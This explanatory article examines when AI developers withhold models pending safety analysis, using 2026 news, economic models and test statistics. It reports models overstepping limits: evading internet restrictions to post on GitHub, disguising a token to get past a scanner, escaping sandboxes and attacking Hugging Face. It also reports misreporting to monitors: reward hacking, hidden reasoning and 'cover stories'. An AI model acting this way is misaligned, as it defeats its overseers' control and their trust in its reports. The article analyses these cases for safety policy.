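# Withholding AI models from release until safety analysis is complete

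## What it means to withhold an AI model from release

Withholding an AI model from release means keeping a finished model from customers and the public until its developer has analyzed the harm it could do. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

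Developers have a reason to wait before releasing a new model because they do not fully know what it can do when its training ends. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Such caution is mostly a standard that companies set for themselves and that critics try to hold them to, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. As of November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

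### From training to release

To build a model, a developer first pretrains it by running enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a neural network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The developer then refines the model for particular uses in post-training, typically alternating between further training and testing until the model meets its specifications. The company's own managers decide when this process starts and stops, and outsiders may not know that a training run is under way.

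An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, or limiting who has access. Most major AI companies have a team that attacks each new model to find out what damage it could do. The team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on how much the model can do without human direction.

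Outside testers also take part. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave two government bodies, the UK's AISI and the American CAISI, non-public versions of their misuse classifiers, which are separate models that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. The government testers found ways past them, including "universal jailbreaks", and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic has also given evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and from SecureBio and Accenture what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls "employee-like access", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). These testers can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but the company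 still decides whether to release it. Amodei wants American law to let regulators block a commercial release, and also internal training or deployment, where they find the risk unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work, before or without any outside release. It can start well before the public hears of the model. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding system, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex versions, and Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. Definitions vary. In much of the literature, the term covers only systems that the developer alone can use. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that does "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even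 if customers can buy the same model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that unclear lines between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" could leave internal systems that are in real use without any legal obligations.

A model withheld from release may still affect people outside the company if it is used internally. If it writes code for its successor, a fault in it could pass into a product that the public uses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment for this reason. Some rules cover internal use. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from it and to submit quarterly summaries. But developers still decide whether to use a model internally, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, acknowledges a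 significant information gap about how companies do so.

Next may come a limited release, in which the developer gives the model only to selected outside users or blocks some of its abilities. General release makes the model available to any customer or member of the public, usually through a website or an interface that lets other companies' software call it. At this point the developer normally publishes a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and the developer's release decision. Publishing a system card does not prove that the developer ran safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, from December 2025, pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released its v3.2 model with a system card that mentioned no safety evaluations. DeepSeek may have run some without publishing the results.

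DeepSeek's model was also open-weight, meaning that the numbers that make up the model were published so that anyone could run or alter it. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of the control it would have over a hosted model, where it can still monitor use, tighten safeguards and ban customers after release. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. After the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but it still circulates widely.

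Real projects are less orderly than this sequence. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the standard stages for convenience, but warns that risks cut across them and that testing before deployment is a poor predictor of how an AI agent will behave in use.

### Three rules that go by one name

"No release until the safety analysis is complete" can mean at least three things, and a developer can comply with one while violating another.

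The *tests-finished rule* forbids release until the developer has run every test it planned. Once the tests are done, the rule is satisfied, whatever the results. Google rolled out Gemini 3 Deep Think in December 2025 "after delays for safety evaluations", according to *AI Roundup 147*. The rule produces delays of this kind.

The *faults-fixed rule* forbids release until the developer has repaired the deficiencies it has identified. A deficiency is a specific way the model or a safeguard falls short of what the developer intended, such as a classifier that misses a class of dangerous requests. The rule's effect depends heavily on how thoroughly the developer tests, since a company that does little testing will find few deficiencies to fix.

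The *risk-limit rule* forbids release until residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, is below a stated limit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was similar in spirit. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the original idea was that the company would test for dangerous capabilities, judge the level of risk from the results, and hold back a model it found too risky until it had sufficient mitigations. Anthropic has since revised the policy more than once.

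The rules can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a developer plans thirty evaluations for Model K and announces that it will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model contributes to a disaster with mass casualties. It completes all thirty and finds one minor fault: in two less common languages, Model K sometimes leaves out a standard warning when it answers questions about medicines. The developer estimates the yearly risk of disaster at 1 in 50,000. Two of the rules permit release because the tests are finished and the estimated risk is under the limit, but the faults-fixed rule doesn't permit it until the developer fixes the missing warnings.

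Now suppose engineers have repaired the warning and know of no other fault, but one of the thirty evaluations has four days left to run. It tests how the model behaves during a week of unsupervised programming. The developer's risk estimate is 1 in 20,000 even allowing for the worst plausible result of that test, so only the tests-finished rule blocks Model K's release.

In a third version, all thirty evaluations are complete, no fault is open and every safeguard works as designed, but Model K has proved highly capable in chemistry. The developer estimates that determined attackers will sometimes get past even good safeguards, putting the risk at 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. Only the risk-limit rule blocks release. With no fault to repair, the developer could invent a stronger safeguard, remove some of the model's knowledge of chemistry, restrict it to vetted users, or keep it in-house.

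| Model K | Tests-finished rule | Faults-fixed rule | Risk-limit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests complete, minor fault open, risk 1 in 50,000 | permits | **blocks** | permits |
| One test still running, no known fault, risk 1 in 20,000 | **blocks** | permits | permits |
| Tests complete, no known fault, risk 1 in 2,000 | permits | permits | **blocks** |

If excessive risk itself counts as a deficiency, the faults-fixed rule would block the third version too, but engineers could no longer tell from the word "deficiency" what to repair. The rule may also seem too strict about small faults, since it holds back a whole model over a warning missing in two languages. A developer can soften it by counting only *blocking deficiencies*, meaning known faults that it judges serious enough to stop a release. Model K would then be released in the first version. But if the developer judges seriousness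 only by how much each fault adds to the risk, the softened rule becomes much more like a risk limit, without the stated number that would let outsiders check the judgment.

A company can adopt all three rules at once, and may mean to do so when it promises to finish "safety work" before release. To judge whether it kept such a promise, a reader needs to know which of the three rules the promise covered.

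### Decisions that resemble withholding

All three rules apply at the point of release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the literature on safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for concentrating on that point. It argues that developers in older safety-critical industries have to justify their decisions throughout design and development, with testing as one step among many. A company that takes this view may intervene much earlier by pausing training, which stops work on a model that may not yet be usable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described one such pause in September 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) listed releasing to selected partners first, slowing releases and pausing training as separate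 measures. A company can pause training while still selling finished models, or withhold a finished model while training the next.

Recall, unlike withholding, happens after release. The developer of a hosted model can switch off access but cannot undo what customers have already done with the model. Recall hardly works for open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a mistaken release is much more serious.

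Companies also delay products because they are not good enough, or because staff have more urgent work. In December 2025 OpenAI reportedly put off advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse so that its teams could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. From outside, such a delay can look just like withholding, but a company withholding a model for safety would not end the delay just because the model already delighted customers.

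Finally, withholding a model differs from deciding never to release it. A developer that withholds a model intends to release it once it has completed a test, repaired a fault, reduced a risk or met some other condition. If a company announces a hold without naming a condition, outsiders cannot tell whether the hold is permanent.

### The reports of 30 November 2026

Journalists conflated several of these decisions when Amodei (2026) described two main delays at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about this delay in full. Separately, Anthropic had paused the *general release* of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

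The Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) correctly reported a training delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, from CNN's wire service, reported both the training delay and the release hold as separate decisions. Other articles confused the two. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) announced a paused release but then described six weeks of postponed training. Johnson applied the six weeks to the public release, although the same article quotes Amodei's separate account of the release hold. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* opened with a postponed release and explained further down that the decision concerned pretraining.

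The mistake matters because the two delays concern different models. A model whose pretraining had not begun in November had no finished version to test, repair or sell, so none of the three rules could apply to it. The six-week training delay therefore doesn't show how long Anthropic will keep a finished model off the market. The release hold is better evidence of that, and Amodei tied it to the quality of the classifiers and gave no date. Someone who confuses the two delays would expect the held models to appear in January, but Anthropic had scheduled only the start of a training run for that month, and said it might postpone the run again.

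The delays also protect against different risks. Better classifiers make it harder for customers to misuse a model that already works. The pretraining delay didn't address risks from models already on sale, but was meant to give Anthropic time to secure its next model's weights against theft and to improve that model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend.

A training delay is also harder for outsiders to check than a withheld release. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one generation of models and be switching its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. The public can at least see whether a finished model is on sale, though it has to take the company's word for the reason.

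## The case for waiting and the objections to it

The case for withholding a model rests on four premises: some of the harm a model can do is irreversible; much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk; the developer knows of faults that users cannot see; and the developer can still release the model after waiting, but may be unable to take it back after releasing it. If all four hold, a developer that knows of a serious fault has good reason to repair it before release. But each premise faces a serious objection, and even together the premises don't establish how long a wait is worthwhile.

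### Harm that nobody can undo

An AI model's actions can quickly become permanent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model found a faster way to train small language models. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model got around the restrictions on its internet access and posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak was harmless, but OpenAI could have done no more to get the information back if the model had posted stolen passwords.

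Irreversibility is a reason to wait only when a fault could plausibly lead to something permanent, such as deaths, a leak of dangerous information or the spread of open weights. If a hosted model omits a warning about a medicine, for example, its developer can usually correct the fault with an update, and few users will have come to harm.

A developer may also object that holding back its model won't prevent the harm, because a rival's model already poses the same danger. By this argument, the developer should consider only *marginal risk*, the risk that its release adds to what people already face. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was finalising a similar model when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. If attackers could have used OpenAI's model instead, holding back Mythos Preview would have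 achieved little.

But OpenAI planned to give its model only to a small set of companies, so most attackers would have had neither model. Marginal risk depends on which models dangerous people can use, and a similar model in a rival's laboratory adds little to what they can do. A second model on the market also gives attackers a second set of safeguards to try, and they need to defeat only the weaker one. If a developer argues that its model adds little risk because customers can already buy an equally capable one, it must also accept that those customers lose little by waiting.

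The objection is much stronger when an equally dangerous model is already available as open weights. Even then, a developer should be careful about predicting what its rivals will do, because if two companies each expect the other to release a model, both can end up releasing models they would otherwise have withheld.

### People who never chose the risk

A customer who signs up for a chatbot accepts some risk that it will misbehave, but a hospital whose computers are attacked by criminals using that chatbot has not. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had not agreed to be a target either when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test in July 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He fears that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers, or botnet,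 to take over the internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one chief executive's forecast, and no measurement supports the figure, but damage on anything like that scale would fall largely on people who had never used the model.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) present an economic model of this problem in which a firm decides how far to scale up a risky technology. The firm's payoff is u = g(v), where v is society's payoff and g is an increasing, convex function with g(0) = 0. Convexity means that the firm gives more weight to gains relative to losses than society does, either because outsiders bear part of the harm or because the firm captures an outsized share of the gains.

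Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would bring society either a gain of 10 or a loss of 10, and that the firm would receive the whole gain but bear only 2 of the loss. If the chance of a loss is 60 percent, society's expected loss is 2 (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2), while the firm's expected gain is 2.8 (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2). A firm that followed its own interest would therefore release the model, even if it were entirely honest.

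Delaying a model's release also harms people who had no say in the decision. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that no doctor could have treated fifty years ago. If AI speeds up medical research, some patients will die because a useful model arrived late. Delay can also deprive people of protection. In his November essay, Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Programmers who could use a withheld model to find and fix weaknesses in their software remain exposed until they get it.

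A short delay postpones most of these benefits without destroying them. A drug that reaches the market six weeks late can still treat patients for decades, and a developer can sometimes give defenders early access while keeping the model from everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a patient who dies during those six weeks suffers a loss as irreversible as any the delay was meant to prevent. Advocates of waiting therefore have to count the bystanders a delay would harm as well as those it would protect, and the company's profits are a poor measure of either the harm or the protection.

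### Faults that users cannot see

By the time a model is ready for sale, its developer has seen it fail hundreds of tests, but customers know only what the developer chooses to publish. Koh and Sanguanmoo similarly assume that a firm always knows at least as much as its regulator. A customer can't refuse a risk she doesn't know about, or demand a lower price for it. So a developer that releases a model with a known, undisclosed fault has accepted that risk on her behalf.

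Disclosing a flaw would help, but it doesn't fully replace fixing it. If a developer announced exactly how users could get past its misuse classifier, it would be instructing attackers. Disclosure in a system card also wouldn't warn bystanders, because they don't read system cards.

OpenAI's case for *iterative deployment*, which means releasing successive models and learning from how people use them, starts from the worry that the developer doesn't know enough either. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump, so it treated the systems of the day with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant and initially withheld its text generator GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of more useful systems. On that view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers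 learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt.

GPT-2 is a fair example of the downside of excessive caution. OpenAI feared that the larger versions would greatly increase misinformation. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls that concern overblown in hindsight.

The best evidence for OpenAI's position comes from the same long-running model that posted its results on GitHub. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying, and steps that each looked acceptable could add up to something its users would never have approved. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor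 that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. No outsider has confirmed these results, and OpenAI notes that the replays could not reproduce the original behaviour exactly.

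The episode is evidence for learning from use, but much weaker evidence for early general release. OpenAI found the failures while only a limited group inside the company had the model, and it credits the limits and the monitoring with letting it identify the problems and pause. If the model had been on general release, far more people would have depended on it, and some of the failures would have happened on customers' computers. OpenAI accepts that future models may need similar restrictions. It says it may confine some to controlled settings or trusted users, or release only the tools a model has developed, not the model itself.

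It also matters whether the developer already knows of the fault. Real use can reveal unknown faults, but a developer doesn't need to expose the public to a known fault to look for others. It can repair that one first and then learn from a limited release. Iterative deployment does rule out waiting until nobody can find anything wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that some side effects may appear only once a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. If so, waiting in the laboratory would not uncover them all, however long the developer waited.

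### Keeping the option to release later

Because a release is hard to reverse, waiting has what economists call *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by doing, in which a firm learns about a technology by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, in which information arrives over time. In their model the firm can scale the technology up or hold it steady but can never scale it down, so holding back today preserves the chance to stop tomorrow if the news is bad.

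They conclude that a regulator should impose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns. Such a cap gives society the best guaranteed result across everything the firm might know and all the preferences of this convex kind it might have. The firm may also go slower than the cap, perhaps because it has private reasons for worry. In the model, this caution never leaves society worse off on average than if the regulator had steered the technology itself.

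However, an option is worth nothing if the developer learns and fixes nothing in the meantime. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI development made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believes that researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

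Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan's economic model concerns slowing the development of ever more capable AI, rather than holding back one finished model, but it shows how much depends on this number. In the paper's main scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit permits if researchers had learned nothing new about safety. To meet the limit, they would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the rate of progress Gan assumes, with all of a laboratory's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The scenario allows 30 months for development, including 12 months of delay. If safety research were only half as productive, the task would take over 34 months, and no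 plan could meet both the safety limit and the deadline. Gan took the inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the scenario can't be used to determine which case is real.

A developer that has identified a specific fault and a specific repair can estimate how many weeks the work will take and test whether it succeeded. Option value is a weaker argument for a hold with no research plan and no condition for ending it.

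A developer that withholds a model may also gain power, because its own staff can use a model that nobody else has and it can choose which outsiders get access. This is already happening in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that security vendors, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure were scrambling for access to the strongest models, and that the developers were deciding who got it. The arrangement also earned the developers money while both were considering a stock market listing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that companies may increasingly cut back on outside release for competitive gain. A company with this motive could call its decision caution, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise.

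General release isn't a complete remedy, since it would also give power to criminals. Governments or independent bodies could instead help decide who gets early access, and a developer could state in advance what would end the hold. The objection is therefore strong against an indefinite hold, during which the company's advantage over everyone else could keep growing, but weak against six weeks of repairs with a published condition for release.

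### When a withheld model is still in use

Developers often use withheld models internally, which the argument so far has not considered. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, for generating data, and for tasks in which the model acts on its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release it and said it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to sell.

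Withholding a model protects against misuse by customers but does much less about the other dangers. Thieves could still steal the weights. The model could still act against its developer's wishes, and it may have more opportunity to do so inside a company that lets it work on valuable code and on the training of its successors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* pays particular attention to "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a model, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of moving on to a stronger one. A pause in development removes only the second danger, and only while the pause lasts. Withholding a release may remove neither if staff keep using the model and it helps them build the next one.

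The attack on Hugging Face came from models that were being tested. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said that Anthropic and Meta had separately reported models escaping from restricted environments during internal tests. It also said that the UK's AI Security Institute had counted 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cybersecurity tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project.

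In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could ever be safe to release. Some insiders thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

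The sources gave two main reasons for waiting. First, developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced models now write out less of it, and have sometimes hidden it entirely or given their human monitors a misleading "cover story." If so, a developer could finish every planned test and still not know whether to trust the results.

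The report warrants some care because Mills did not name her sources, or say how many of them worked at each company or held each opinion. Two dozen people are too few to establish what "many employees" think at companies of this size, and those who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. But OpenAI's account of its long-running model describes a milder version of the same problem, and neither company's statement to Axios disputed the central claim. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar of Texas as saying that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. That would test their claims better than more anonymous quotes would.

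If the doubters are right, a hold that can end only when somebody invents a new method of control may in practice be a decision never to release. Mills reported that people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use. Under one version of the plan, customers would get products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, without access to the full model. Business Today, summarising the Axios report, added that researchers also saw risks in internal testing and use.

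Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. This answer is sensible, but it is also an admission that merely withholding a release leaves much of the danger in place.

Withholding a model may make some problems harder to find. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* observes that when the public uses a model, its faults become visible and companies often fix them, whereas internal use produces no comparable signals. The paper contrasts this with drug development, in which American companies must submit trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. OpenAI has begun to offer one signal voluntarily, its internal measurements of how well its models predict text, which Pachocki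 (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* even though they would help competitors judge the company's progress. Outsiders can use such figures to estimate how capable an unreleased model is, but not to find out what it's doing inside the company.

An obvious response is to delay internal use as well. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and it has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one model. Amodei, its chief executive, recommended 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. He argued that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

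Waiting to use a model internally can delay the discovery of its failures. OpenAI found the failures in its long-running model through limited internal use. A developer could reasonably allow a small, closely monitored trial while postponing the model's work on core systems and on its successors, but it would still have to recognise when the trial had gone badly enough to stop. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that it couldn't do so safely. Zvi Mowshowitz replied on his blog thezvi that Amodei never explains why he expects the company to notice that it had reached that point. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would not leave the decision to companies, and have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

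### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose a developer knows of a serious fault and needs *d* weeks to fix it. A simple rule compares the harm that waiting would prevent with the benefit that it would cost. The developer should wait if

**q × r × H > B × d**

where *q* is the chance that releasing the model without the fix leads to serious harm, *r* is the share of that risk the fix removes, *H* is the cost of the harm, and *B* is the net benefit that society loses for each week of delay. The longest worthwhile delay is therefore (q × r × H) ÷ B.

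For example, suppose q is 0.02, r is 0.75, H is $10 billion and B is $20 million. All the numbers in this example are invented. The fix would prevent an expected $150 million of harm, so waiting is worthwhile for up to 7.5 weeks. If q is only 0.01, waiting is worthwhile for up to 3.75 weeks. A developer that needs six weeks should therefore wait if the chance of harm is 2 percent and release if it is 1 percent, and it's hard to see how any present test could reliably distinguish between those chances.

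| Invented case | Harm prevented | Benefit lost per week | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm 2 percent | $150 million | $20 million | 7.5 weeks |
| Chance of harm 1 percent | $75 million | $20 million | 3.75 weeks |
| 2 percent, but half the harm would happen anyway through a rival's model | $75 million | $20 million | 3.75 weeks |
| The same, and the rival's model also supplies half the benefit | $75 million | $10 million | 7.5 weeks |
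| 2 percent, but the company counts only its own losses ($500 million) and revenue | $7.5 million | $10 million | 0.75 weeks |

The last row matters most for a norm that companies enforce on themselves. A company that would bear $500 million of a $10 billion disaster, and that earns $10 million a week from the model, should wait about five days if it counts only its own losses and earnings. The best wait for society would be up to seven and a half weeks. The simple rule adds up harms and benefits without regard to who bears them, so it also doesn't account for whether the victims had any say.

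Competitors make it harder to weigh the harm that waiting prevents against the benefit it gives up, because their plans can change during the delay. If a competitor releases a similar model in the third week, waiting may prevent less harm and give up less benefit. The developer would have to redo the comparison, guessing what the competitor will do next.

Suppose the developer is unsure of q and thinks the chance of harm is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 3.5 percent. The average is still 2 percent, so it would wait six weeks for the fix, with an expected net gain of $30 million. Now suppose a one-week test could reveal which figure is right while engineers work on the fix. If the chance is 3.5 percent, the developer waits the full six weeks and society gains $142.5 million. If it is 0.5 percent, the developer releases after a week, at a cost of $20 million. The average gain is about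 $61 million, twice as much as from committing to six weeks. This example of option value suggests that a developer that is very unsure of the risk should often wait briefly, learn what it can and decide again.

The rule can also make waiting look more worthwhile than it is. The developer of a hosted model could release it now and install the fix six weeks later, so waiting would prevent only the harm done in those six weeks. If the 2 percent chance were spread evenly over a year, only about 0.23 percent would fall in that period, and waiting would prevent about $17 million of expected harm at a cost of $120 million. The full 2 percent would count if the developer were publishing the weights, since a later fix wouldn't reach copies people had already downloaded. Most of it might also count for a hosted model if attackers were likely to strike as soon as they got access.

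Few people would accept any dollar figure for some harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan doesn't supply one and reports the risk and the cost separately. In the scenario described earlier, one policy of doing safety research first leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and costs customers 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. A reader can decide that this is worthwhile without putting a price on the catastrophe, though the figures are only as reliable as the judgments behind them.

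The rule also omits any risk from internal use during the delay, and it considers only deploying at once or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies decide whether to adopt AI, adds the option of a limited pilot. When a company can learn enough from the pilot, it does best to run one early and delay full adoption. The paper is about AI's buyers, but a developer can similarly let a few outsiders use its AI model during the delay, which reduces the benefit lost each week and may also reveal how large q is.

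## When a safety analysis counts as complete

A developer that waits for its safety analysis to finish has to decide what counts as finished, because nobody can check everything an AI model might do. Someone who writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can produce 10^400 different requests (most of them nonsense), and a model that works for hours also responds to whatever it encounters. Developers therefore have to choose when to stop, which may be when they have run a fixed list of tests, when a set period ends, when their estimate of the risk falls below a limit, or when they can make a safety case for the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most advanced models, so companies have no agreed standard for choosing among these options.

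### Where developers stop

A fixed test plan is the easiest to check. A developer that writes the plan before testing begins can't quietly drop a test that is going badly. But the plan covers only failures that somebody thought of. OpenAI's long-running model, which got around its internet restrictions to post on GitHub, also misbehaved in a way that tests of single actions would tend to miss. While working on a problem, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, a kind of digital key, so the model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and joined them only when it used the token. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

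A time limit lets staff, customers and outside testers plan. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones is one example. Two weeks may be enough for a small update but far too short for a model that can work for days on a single task, and a company in a hurry can shorten the period. The outcome when time runs out without an answer also matters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI adopted a cautious default in August 2026 for alerts about its most capable models. Staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A release deadline could work the same way, with the model staying in-house if an important test is still inconclusive.

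A risk limit addresses what people care about, and it doesn't make a developer hold back a model over trivial faults. Its weakness is that the developer must estimate how likely severe harm is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A developer can't measure how often that happens by running repeated tests, so it has to build the estimate from smaller facts and a good deal of judgment. A company that wants to release a model may find it easier to revise that estimate than to change the model.

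A safety case can combine test results, risk estimates and experience from real use, and it requires the developer to explain why this evidence justifies a release. But it has no natural end, so somebody has to decide when the argument is good enough, and that person may work for the company that wants to sell the model.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model fails at some constant but unknown rate *p*, and each test is an independent, random draw from the tasks the model will face in use. The chance that it gets through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

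**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is 0.1%. The true rate might be zero, but the tests can't exclude a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a model that carries out 10 million tasks a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible in 10 million tasks |
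|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

If each trial takes an hour, 30 million trials take more than 3,400 years of running time. A developer can run many copies at once, but a person or an automated system also has to judge whether each trial was a failure.

A single failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The developer will presumably repair the fault, but it can't then simply add new successes to the old ones, because the repair has changed the model. It also can't keep repairing and retesting until it gets a clean run, then treat that run as the only one. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If its developer runs the test 14 times and none of the repairs changes the failure rate, the chance of at least one clean run is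 51%.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If a developer writes 100 test questions and rewords each one 30 times, it has 3,000 trials. But if the model handles all 30 versions of a question the same way, the developer has learned about only 100 cases, and the bound is 3%.

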